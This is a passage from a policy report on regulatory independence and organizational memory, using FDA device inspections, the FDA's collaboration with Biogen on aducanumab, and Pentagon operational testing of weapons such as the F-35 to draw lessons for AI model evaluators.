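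Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is more like the second kind of job. A beginner can't make up for a lack of skill by reporting every small irregularity, because the important question is often whether the model could have done better with a different setup. General experience should therefore help an AI evaluator more than it helped Florida's restaurant inspectors.

The device study suggests that inspectors' skill transfers between plants. Their grades were most reliable at plants they had never visited, and the average inspector had done about 23 inspections elsewhere. But more of this experience did not make their grades more predictive, so much of the skill may have come from their training and from rules that are the same at every plant. AI evaluators have few such rules, so their first evaluation of a company will probably be less reliable than an FDA inspector's first inspection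 of a plant.

A good checklist may also protect inspectors from some of the effects of familiarity. Jin and Lee found that Florida's inspectors detected 11 percent more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 things to look for. That is almost as large as the gain from sending a new inspector, and the agency kept the knowledge its inspectors already had of each restaurant. Using the device was also associated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning from restaurants, which makes it more likely that the extra violations mattered.

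### Rotation and sequencing

Ball and colleagues proposed two remedies. Rotation would never send an inspector to the same plant twice, while sequencing would let an inspector return, but not for two inspections in a row. INFORMS reported that rotation could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20 percent, for $800,000 in extra travel, which is about $8,000 per recall avoided.

The visit counts suggest a smaller benefit. If plants were otherwise alike, replacing every returning inspector with one new to the plant would cut recalls by only about 8 percent. The published figure may be higher because returning inspectors were more common at plants with many products and frequent recalls. Even at 8 percent, the travel would cost about $20,000 per recall avoided, which is probably still cheap. Neither figure includes the time inspectors would spend getting to know unfamiliar plants, and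 both assume that the repeat visits caused the extra recalls.

The FDA knew about the danger long before the study. Macher and colleagues say that it tried to vary which inspector visited which drug plant, to keep inspectors from being captured. It did not do this very well at device plants, where a third of the inspections were by someone who had been there before and nearly a quarter were by the same person as the previous one. When the device study appeared in 2017, the FDA was introducing a new inspection scheme called "program alignment", and Medtech Insight's *BFFs With FDA?* asked how it might affect repeat visits. It is unclear whether the agency later adopted either rotation or sequencing.

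Manufacturers and inspectors both told Macher and colleagues that differences between inspectors discourage plants from making improvements. In the drug study, the strictest inspector was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to call for official action. When a new inspector arrives, a plant can defend its existing methods by arguing that the last inspector approved them, but it has no such defense if it has switched to a better process. AI companies might likewise hesitate to redesign a safeguard that one team of evaluators had accepted if a different team with different standards were coming next.

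With so few companies to rotate between, AI evaluators would probably find sequencing more practical than the strict rotation that banking agencies impose on some of their examiners. Two teams within an institute, or the UK and US institutes, could take turns leading the tests of a company's successive models. Each team would return with its knowledge of the company largely intact and could compare its findings with the other team's. The turns would have to be short, perhaps one major release each, or much of what the returning team knew would be out of date.

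## FDA drug reviewers and Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

While inspectors check how a company makes a drug, other FDA staff decide whether the drug works and is safe enough to sell. These reviewers may advise a company for years and then judge its application. They went beyond advising with Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm. From mid-2019, the FDA's neurology reviewers spent a year working with Biogen to make sense of two trials the company had abandoned. Congress later published internal records of this work, which show in unusual detail what the reviewers learned and how they reached their decision.

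### Reviewers who specialize in a disease

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases, ending with large trials to confirm that it works. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, explains that companies can request several types of formal meeting with the FDA during this process. Type A and Type B meetings are for specific situations, such as rescuing a stalled programme or discussing a new application, while Type C meetings can cover many other topics. The FDA is supposed to send the company minutes of each meeting within 30 days. FDA guidance also encourages reviewers to advise companies on particular trials and on the whole programme.

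The FDA groups its drug reviewers by disease rather than by company. Its Office of Neuroscience handles Alzheimer's drugs from every manufacturer, and a company that also makes a cancer drug deals with a different office for it. An Alzheimer's reviewer needs to know how the disease progresses and which memory tests detect a real change, and that knowledge applies to any company's drug. A reviewer who has seen several companies' trials fail can warn the next company about the same mistake. UK AISI also seems to organize its teams by subject and may benefit in the same way.

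Each application also goes to specialists outside the disease office. Statisticians check whether the results could be due to chance, and clinical pharmacologists study how a drug's effects depend on the dose. Both groups have their own managers, so the head of neuroscience can disagree with the statisticians but does not supervise them.

Reviewers put much of what they learn into writing. The FDA publishes guidance on how to test drugs for particular diseases, and its staff have a desk reference guide to the steps of a review. Reviewers record their conclusions on a drug's benefits and risks in a standard framework. When the FDA approves a drug, it usually publishes the reviews. The main document on aducanumab is nearly 400 pages long, according to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*.

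Outsiders have had less access to the reasons for rejections. The FDA had begun publishing the letters that tell companies why it rejected a drug, but it appears to have paused this by November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Reviewers can still consult the letters, but other companies can no longer learn from new ones.

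### Two trials with different results

Aducanumab removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two large trials of identical design, known as 301 and 302. In March 2019 it stopped both because an analysis of about half the patients indicated that neither was likely to succeed.

By then more data had come in, and the results of the two trials conflicted. In trial 302, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In trial 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

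At a conference in Philadelphia two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research described the findings to Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers. Dunn suggested a formal Type C meeting. The FDA later told congressional staff that such conversations at conferences were common. At the Type C meeting on 14 June 2019, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

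*Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, includes the minutes of the group's first meeting, on 2 July. The listed participants were ten FDA staff and about twenty Biogen staff. A small leadership team from both sides, including an FDA statistician, would meet twice a week. The minutes include a call for "scientific rigor and equipoise" and a statement that the team "should feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward".

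The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. Their breakdown adds up to 118: 45 working-group meetings with Dunn and a Biogen vice president, seven without them, and 66 other calls and email exchanges. The true total is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record. Biogen took the minutes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, but FDA staff did not archive all of them. The committees found no official record of what anyone said in the 66 other exchanges.

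### What the joint work explained

The group first used statistical models to estimate what would have happened if both trials had run to the end. The FDA's statisticians took part in this step, and the two sides concluded that the data were still usable despite the early stop. They then tried to work out why the trials had produced different results.

Dosing was one possible reason the two trials had different results. People with a gene variant called APOE ε4 are more likely to develop brain swelling on the drug, so Biogen at first gave them a lower dose. When it raised their dose partway through, trial 301 had already enrolled more of its patients than the other trial had, so fewer people in trial 301 received the full course. Among patients who had the chance to receive every full dose, the results of the two trials were similar.

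A few unusual patients also affected the averages. Nine people in the high-dose group of trial 301 got worse very quickly, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. When reviewers left out all such patients, the high dose in trial 301 went from 2 percent worse than the placebo to 6 percent better. That is far short of the 22 percent in trial 302, so these patients explain only a small part of the difference between the trials.

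This detailed knowledge of one company's trials would have been hard to get from the headline results. The FDA often reanalyses companies' data itself, so it might have found the same patterns alone, though probably more slowly. However, the explanations came after the results were known, and anyone who searches a failed trial for reasons to discount it will probably find some. The FDA's statistical reviewer also questioned the argument about dosing, because patients without the gene variant received the high dose from the start yet generally benefited less than those who had it.

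### How the statisticians dropped out

In September 2019 the statistical reviewer told colleagues at an internal seminar that the evidence for the drug was insufficient. The neurology reviewers did not attend. In October they told Biogen that the evidence so far pointed towards full approval. The FDA's internal review, completed in May 2021, found no evidence that the two offices had discussed their disagreement at that point.

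The statisticians stopped attending the working group at about the same time. The statistical reviewer said the neurology division had told the statisticians it no longer needed them, because the remaining work concerned doses and their effects. The neurology division's clinical reviewer said the statisticians were not engaged in this exploratory work and were possibly uncomfortable with it. The statisticians still voiced their doubts at the formal Type C meetings, but the neurology reviewers seem to have taken those doubts as a statistician's usual caution about post hoc analysis rather than as opposition to the drug.

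Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and the FDA aimed to decide by December, which left little time to settle the disagreement. The neurology office did not realize how serious the disagreement was until about ten days before it had to send its papers to a committee of outside advisers.

### The shared briefing document

The FDA and a drug's maker normally write separate briefing documents for outside advisers, but the FDA and Biogen wrote one together for aducanumab. The FDA's cancer office had introduced this joint format to avoid repetition and had used it nine times, but its staff said they would hesitate to use it when reviewers disagreed.

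The drafting blurred the line between the FDA's views and Biogen's. FDA staff sent Biogen advance drafts of the agency's own comments. On 9 October 2020, they also asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's part of the document. The advisers then read it as the company's argument.

The statisticians saw the joint document only two or three days before their comments were due. Their own review was an appendix that started on page 246 of more than 300. The internal review concluded that the joint format was inappropriate in this case and that the document did not appear to give the two sides equal weight.

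When the committee met on 6 November, ten of its 11 members voted that it was unreasonable to treat trial 302 as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The members largely agreed with the statistical review, even though it was in an appendix.

### Approval on different grounds

The FDA then took the case to an internal council of senior experts, which met on 31 March and 7 April 2021. Most members thought the evidence did not meet the standard for ordinary approval and recommended another trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval instead, but the council did not discuss this further.

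Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases and seem likely to be better than existing treatments. A company can get it by showing that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict that patients will improve, instead of showing the improvement itself. The company then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain, which the drug clearly reduced.

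FDA leaders discussed accelerated approval on 26 April, told Biogen about it two days later and approved the drug on 7 June. According to BioPharma Dive, only the head of the biostatistics office argued for rejection at the April meeting. The FDA did not consult the outside committee again, although Dunn had told its members in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) told the committee's chair that the members' doubts had led the FDA to reconsider accelerated approval. Three committee members resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

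The decision also contradicted the FDA's written guidance from 2018, in which the agency advised companies that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit to patients. The FDA told congressional staff that its view had changed because of newer data from trials of aducanumab and two similar drugs, one of which belonged to a competitor, Eli Lilly. Reviewers were thus using evidence from one company's drug to judge another's, but the FDA had not updated the guidance before it acted.

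Later trials of similar drugs gave mixed results. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, had slowed patients' decline. Two months later Roche's gantenerumab failed. Amyloid may therefore be a reasonable surrogate for some drugs, but neither result shows whether aducanumab helped anyone.

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price, but earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. According to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, with about 1,000 patients enrolled at more than 200 sites. The trial therefore never settled whether the working group's explanations were right.

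### The FDA's defence

The FDA's internal review concluded that the amount of collaboration with Biogen had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate. Millions of people had Alzheimer's, no treatment could slow it, and two identical trials had produced conflicting results. Under FDA policy, reviewers were supposed to engage with companies in such situations. After the congressional report appeared, the agency told Fortune (2022) that "it is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" so that it has enough information to decide.

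The records support part of this defence. In June 2019 the neurology office listed five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work and that Biogen should run another trial. The FDA also audited how Biogen had handled the trial data and found no problem.

But the internal review was not very independent. The FDA's Office of Medical Policy conducted it and interviewed six people. The head of that office had supported accelerated approval a month before the review was finished. The public did not see the review until Congress released parts of it in December 2022.

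The pattern of opinions also does not fit a simple story in which closeness to Biogen made people favour its drug.

| Group | Part in the working group | View of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology reviewers | Led the FDA's side throughout | Approve |
| FDA clinical pharmacologists | None listed at the first meeting | Approve |
| FDA statisticians | Took part until about October 2019 | Reject |
| Outside advisers | None | Ten against relying on trial 302, one uncertain |
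| Internal expert council | None as a group | Most members found the evidence insufficient for ordinary approval |
| Senior leaders in April 2021 | Mostly none | Most backed accelerated approval |

The clinical pharmacologists supported the drug, though they were not prominent in the joint work. The heads of the FDA's cancer and biological-products centres, whom the agency consulted, also supported it. They had heard the case for the drug from colleagues who had worked with Biogen, but they had no year-long relationship with the company to protect.

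Enthusiasm for the drug may also have led to the collaboration rather than resulted from it. Dunn already thought trial 302 might be "a home run" when the FDA agreed to the working group, before anyone had done the joint analyses. The statistician had likewise formed a negative view before leaving the group. The case is therefore weak evidence that close contact changes minds, though it better supports the idea that a team working closely with a company can lose its critics and then spend a year developing one side of an argument.

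### Which safeguards worked

The separate statistical review worked best. The neurology office could leave the statisticians out of meetings, but it could not write their review or keep it from the advisers. If the statisticians had reported to Dunn, people outside the FDA might never have learned of the disagreement.

The outside advisers also did their job. They had no continuing relationship with Biogen, and they were not misled by a document that favoured approval. The advisers and the internal council together seem to have prevented ordinary approval, since FDA leaders said they turned to the accelerated route only after the council's unfavourable response. Biogen therefore had to run another trial, but it could sell the drug in the meantime. The agency got around both groups' objections by switching to accelerated approval without asking either group about it.

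Written dissent had less effect on the decision. Under FDA policy, staff should take a dispute up the management chain when reviewers in one discipline cannot accept a decision. In this case they did so too late, and the head of the Office of New Drugs first heard of the dispute at about the time the advisers' papers were due. But the statisticians' objections are now public, so outsiders can judge the approval for themselves.

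In July 2021 the head of that office, Peter Stein, proposed better training in record-keeping and new rules for joint briefing documents. The FDA was still carrying out the internal review's recommendations in August 2022. Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, wanted to make the joint document standard for cancer drugs, and according to Pink Sheet its use was likely to stay limited to those drugs for now.

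Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group whose complaints had prompted the internal review, argued that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of the neurology office's staff. A stronger remedy would be a firewall between staff who advise a company and staff who judge its application. The reviewers would have no stake in the advice given to the company, but they would need good records to benefit from what the advisers had learned, and the FDA didn't have such records for aducanumab. The AI institutes face the same choice because they also help strengthen the safeguards they assess.

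### Reviewers' later jobs

Reviewers often go on to work for the drug industry. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the medical journal *BMJ* on 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry.

The study looked at where reviewers went next, not at the quality of their reviews, so it does not show that they had been lenient. Drug companies, like banks, may simply want people who know the rules. Because reviewers specialise by disease, they deal with many possible employers. A reviewer who hopes for an industry job gains little by favouring one company, but may want to avoid being known to all of them as difficult.

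### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost many employees in 2025. That March, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs but said it would spare drug reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency was still recovering from the losses and that the staff shortage was affecting drug companies. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* had also described trouble with hiring that September.

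The FDA's leadership has also been unstable. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner again in December 2026, and some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). Stein, who drew up the plan to prevent another case like aducanumab, left in 2025. So did Peter Marks, one of the senior officials who backed the drug's approval.

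Nobody has measured how much organizational memory the FDA lost. It still has its guidance, archived reviews and minutes of formal meetings. Grouping reviewers by disease should also have limited the loss, because the colleagues who stay know the disease and have seen other companies' trials. An agency with one expert per company would lose more with each resignation.

Informal advice is harder to replace. Drugs take years to develop, so a company may be halfway through a trial when the reviewer who discussed its design resigns. If they discussed it in a formal meeting, a successor can read the minutes, though these may not give all the reasons for the advice. If they discussed it in a call that nobody at the FDA wrote up, like many of the calls about aducanumab, the successor may have to ask the company what the FDA told it.

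## The Pentagon's operational testers

FDA reviewers advise drug companies and also judge their drugs. The US Department of Defense tries to separate these jobs when it buys a weapon. Developmental testing helps engineers build the weapon and checks whether its parts, computer models and prototypes meet the technical terms of the contract. Operational testing evaluates whether ordinary troops can use the weapon in conditions close to combat. Testers judge whether it is effective, meaning that it accomplishes its mission, and suitable, which covers reliability, safety and ease of maintenance.

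A weapon can pass technical tests and still fail when soldiers use it. In the 1990s the Army argued that technical tests were enough to show its Javelin anti-tank missile was ready for combat, although the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the last operational test. When operational testers had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, missiles failed to leave the launch tube because of badly designed wiring, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997).

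### Why Congress created a separate office

In the 1960s the military's test agencies often answered to the organizations developing the weapons. In 1971 the Pentagon told each service to give operational testing to a command independent of its developers. But programme managers, who earn promotion by getting a weapon into production, still had a reason to hide bad results. *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998), from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, names this incentive as a main reason Congress then intervened.

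Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. By then, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had become an embarrassment. The military services' own agencies still run the tests, but DOT&E's staff, called action officers, approve the plans, observe the trials and analyse the data. The director then reports to the defense secretary and to Congress.

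The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon from going beyond a low initial rate of production until operational testing is complete. It also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, except where the military plans to have them operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. In tests of the Tomahawk missile, for example, contractors maintained the equipment because they also maintained it in real operations. During tests of a new radar for the AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted that service personnel learn to extract the data themselves so that the contractor would not handle it.

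AI evaluators usually rely on the company's engineers to run the model's servers. The exception for combat support would probably cover this, because the same engineers run the model for customers. Having an engineer change a setting for the testers after a private message would be harder to justify, because ordinary customers don't get that help.

The National Research Council thought the American rule was too strict. It wanted contractors to help plan tests and interpret results, because they know things about a weapon that testers need, but to stay out of the testing itself.

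### Joining early

With early involvement, operational testers join a programme while its design can still change. Integrated testing combines developmental and operational tests, so one trial can serve both purposes.

The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommends small, realistic tests throughout a weapon's development and a role for operational testers in writing the requirements. The Pentagon almost never cancels a weapon because it failed an operational test. The Council's panel knew of only four major systems in 12 years for which many observers thought such a failure was a primary cause of cancellation. A test at the end therefore mostly finds faults when they have become expensive to fix. The panel also thought that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, knew less about a weapon than the contractor or the programme's staff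 did, and joining early would narrow that gap.

But testers may become reluctant to criticize decisions they took part in. From 1995, action officers sat on "integrated product teams", working groups that tried to resolve testing disagreements early. One officer told GAO about being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach consensus. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that DOT&E join these teams only as a nonvoting member. That would keep DOT&E from formally approving a team's choices, but would do little about the pressure of disagreeing with the same colleagues for several years.

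The Council proposed keeping DOT&E's final evaluation independent. But it also proposed giving DOT&E more say over requirements and test budgets, so DOT&E would sometimes judge a weapon against standards it had helped to set.

GAO's 13 case studies suggest that it is useful for testers to have some distance from the service. In five of them, DOT&E and the service's testers drew different conclusions, often from the same data, and DOT&E's were often less favourable. For instance, Army testers found the M1A2 tank suitable for combat, while DOT&E found it unreliable and unsafe because the turret moved without a command and a machine gun fired by accident. The turret problem returned in a second test in 1995, and only further design changes solved it.

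DOT&E was right about the tank, but it is not clear that closeness had misled the Army's testers. GAO had chosen the 13 cases by judgement and had long defended DOT&E's independence. DOT&E was also in an easier position than the services, because it cared only about performance and did not have to pay for delays. Service officials complained that many of the extra tests DOT&E demanded were unnecessary or unrealistic.

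GAO now puts more weight on the benefits of involving testers early. In a December 2025 report, it recommended that the Pentagon require programmes to involve testers in their plans for buying a weapon and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and rejected one.

### Ten years of testing the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. According to AFOTEC, the Air Force's test agency, a joint team of American, British and Australian testers ran the F-35's operational tests. AFOTEC also certified the simulator they used. DOT&E oversaw the work and approved the governing test plan in March 2013. The last trial took place in September 2023.

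One of the delays came in August 2018, when DOT&E's director, Robert Behler, postponed the start by two months to wait for newer software, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Delays F-35 Operational Testing Until November For Software Upgrades*. Starting on time would have meant testing software that the programme was about to replace. AI evaluators also have to choose between testing now and waiting when a company offers them an early version of a model.

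The simulator caused a much longer delay. Test ranges cannot reproduce every combat situation, so the plan required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly a virtual F-35 against virtual enemies. The simulator was originally due in 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. Testers had to show that the simulation was accurate enough before the trials could count, and they kept finding deficiencies.

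In January 2023 the programme hoped to finish the trials by the end of August. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* called that date "at risk" because testers might find more problems. They did find more, and the team finished three weeks late, on 21 September. The warning reflected what DOT&E had learned from earlier delays, but a newcomer who had read the history of missed dates could have given it too.

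Testers' familiarity with the simulator was probably more useful once the trials began. According to DOT&E, 65 deficiencies remained when the simulator went into use. The programme planned to correct them before and during tests of Block 4, the F-35's next major upgrade. If the virtual aircraft missed a target, testers had to decide whether the F-35 or the simulator was at fault. A newcomer could learn the deficiencies from a list, but someone who had spent years checking the simulator would have a better idea of which ones could affect a particular result.

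In its report for 2022, DOT&E wrote that the programme was still giving units new aircraft software that was "immature" and "deficient". In a later assessment of Block 4, it concluded that the programme's process for continuously developing and delivering upgrades "is not working", and that the fleet was less reliable than the services expected. POGO obtained a redacted copy of the assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Defense Daily.

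These findings did not stop production. DOT&E published its main report in February 2024, and the next month the Pentagon approved full-rate production and told the programme to manage parts of its work as two major subprogrammes. Lockheed had produced over 900 aircraft by the time the trials ended, according to Breaking Defense (2023), all officially at the "low" initial rate. The law required the test before full production, but with so many aircraft already built, a bad result could hardly have led to cancellation. Late findings are less of a problem in AI, because a company can replace a model's safeguards much more cheaply than the Pentagon can rebuild 900 aircraft.

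Some of what government reviewers know about the F-35 is still not public. The Pentagon blocked the release of a June 2026 GAO report on the programme because it contained controlled information, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

### Where testers keep what they learn

Many of the people who write a ten-year test plan will leave before it ends, so testers need good records. In 1998 the National Research Council found no well-maintained collection of test data that evaluators could use across programmes. The people who designed operational tests often could not get results from similar weapons or from earlier developmental tests.

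The Council illustrates the danger with a fictitious ship-based missile that uses technology from an older land-based one. The older missile had proved unreliable in cold, wet conditions, but the person designing the new missile's test never sees those results and leaves such conditions out. The test is also small, with only a 60 percent chance of revealing the fault. The new missile passes, and the military later has to withdraw it for 12 months of repairs. The Council says that each of these problems had occurred with real systems.

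Old results are especially valuable in weapons testing because new ones cost so much. Suppose the military plans to buy 1,000 missiles, and about 80 percent should come within lethal range of their targets. Testers want to estimate the true share to within 5 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence. For a very large stock of missiles, the number they must fire is:

n = 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 173.2

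The figure 1.645 is the standard multiplier for 90 percent confidence. Rounding up gives 174 missiles. Because the military plans to buy only 1,000, a standard correction reduces this to 148, which is still 15 percent of the total. AI evaluators can often repeat a test hundreds of times without using anything up, so they need old results more for deciding what to test than for statistical precision.

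The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit whose analysts support DOT&E under contract, now holds much of the Pentagon's test data. The people who run trials for the services' test agencies have further knowledge. In 1987, GAO found that DOT&E had failed to keep accurate records of its principal activities.

Some lessons do pass between programmes. Most electronic warfare systems, which jam or deceive an enemy's sensors, had failed to meet all their requirements. By 1998 new electronic warfare programmes were planning for operational tests early, according to the National Research Council. While reviewing one Navy missile, DOT&E noticed that the practice targets were unrealistic, a problem that also affected the Navy's other ship-based air defences. After a missile shot down an F-16 over Bosnia in 1995, DOT&E required the Navy to test a jammer against that type of missile.

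DOT&E is well placed to spread such lessons because it sees every service's programmes. The examples show that an office working across many programmes can turn a failure in one into a requirement for the next. UK AISI did much the same after the Mythos 5 incident, when it wrote new rules for all its tests. None of the Pentagon examples shows that an officer who knew one contractor well did better work on another contractor's weapon.

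### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the civilian posts by unit, but those for May 2025 add up to only 89.

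| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office partly recovered, to 45 posts. The cyber unit regained most of its posts, but the land unit had about a quarter of its earlier number.

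Hegseth argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that DOT&E performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon intended to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. Waiting years for better weapons also endangers soldiers, and GAO agrees that the reorganization streamlined some processes.

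The Pentagon could also argue that DOT&E has fewer programmes per person than it did in 1997. It then had 41 authorized staff to oversee the operational testing of 219 programmes, or about five each. Its 45 civilian posts now cover 173 programmes, or about four each. But GAO was already worried about the workload in 1997, and today's weapons depend far more on software. The comparison also leaves out IDA's analysts and DOT&E's separate work on whether weapons survive enemy fire.

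Critics reply that the office cannot do what the law requires of it. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". The U.S. Code (*10 USC 139*) requires the director to have "sufficient professional staff". In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the office and for outside analysts to support it. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers argued that the Pentagon was not complying and asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate.

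The cut deprived the office of several sources of knowledge at once. For about two months, action officers lacked access to IDA's central test data while they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. The order also removed the senior deputy directors, who according to GAO had provided continuity when administrations and directors changed. Action officers said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and they identified a particular gap in electronic warfare. Because they were trained testers, their complaint suggests that general testing skill does not fully replace knowledge of a particular kind of weapon. But this is their own assessment, and nobody has compared their work on familiar and unfamiliar programmes.

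DOT&E's list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight, so it is unclear how many it would have dropped without the cut. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a faster buying process that skips some usual steps.

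GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a fault that nobody looked for is hard to confirm, and weapons that DOT&E stopped overseeing in 2025 may not be used in combat for years. GAO also relied partly on interviews with the remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in a larger office. As with the FDA's staff losses, nobody has measured how much organizational memory the office has lost. Congress had asked for a report on the effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 budget, but DOT&E had not delivered it by May.

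Outsiders also have less to check. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, and that lawmakers demanded an explanation. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. According to POGO, the files were still on the site in mid-August, though without links, and the group has posted its own copies.

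The smaller office is also moving towards working more closely with the people whose weapons it evaluates. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes engaging with programme managers early, using contractors' test data and greatly reducing the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Amy Henninger, who became director in March 2026, also favours integrating developmental and operational tests, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*.

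Early engagement could help a small staff find faults sooner, and the law still bars contractors from conducting the final tests. But action officers need time to check data that others collected. In 1987, GAO found that many of DOT&E's supposedly independent assessments repeated the services' own reports word for word, which DOT&E officials blamed on understaffing.
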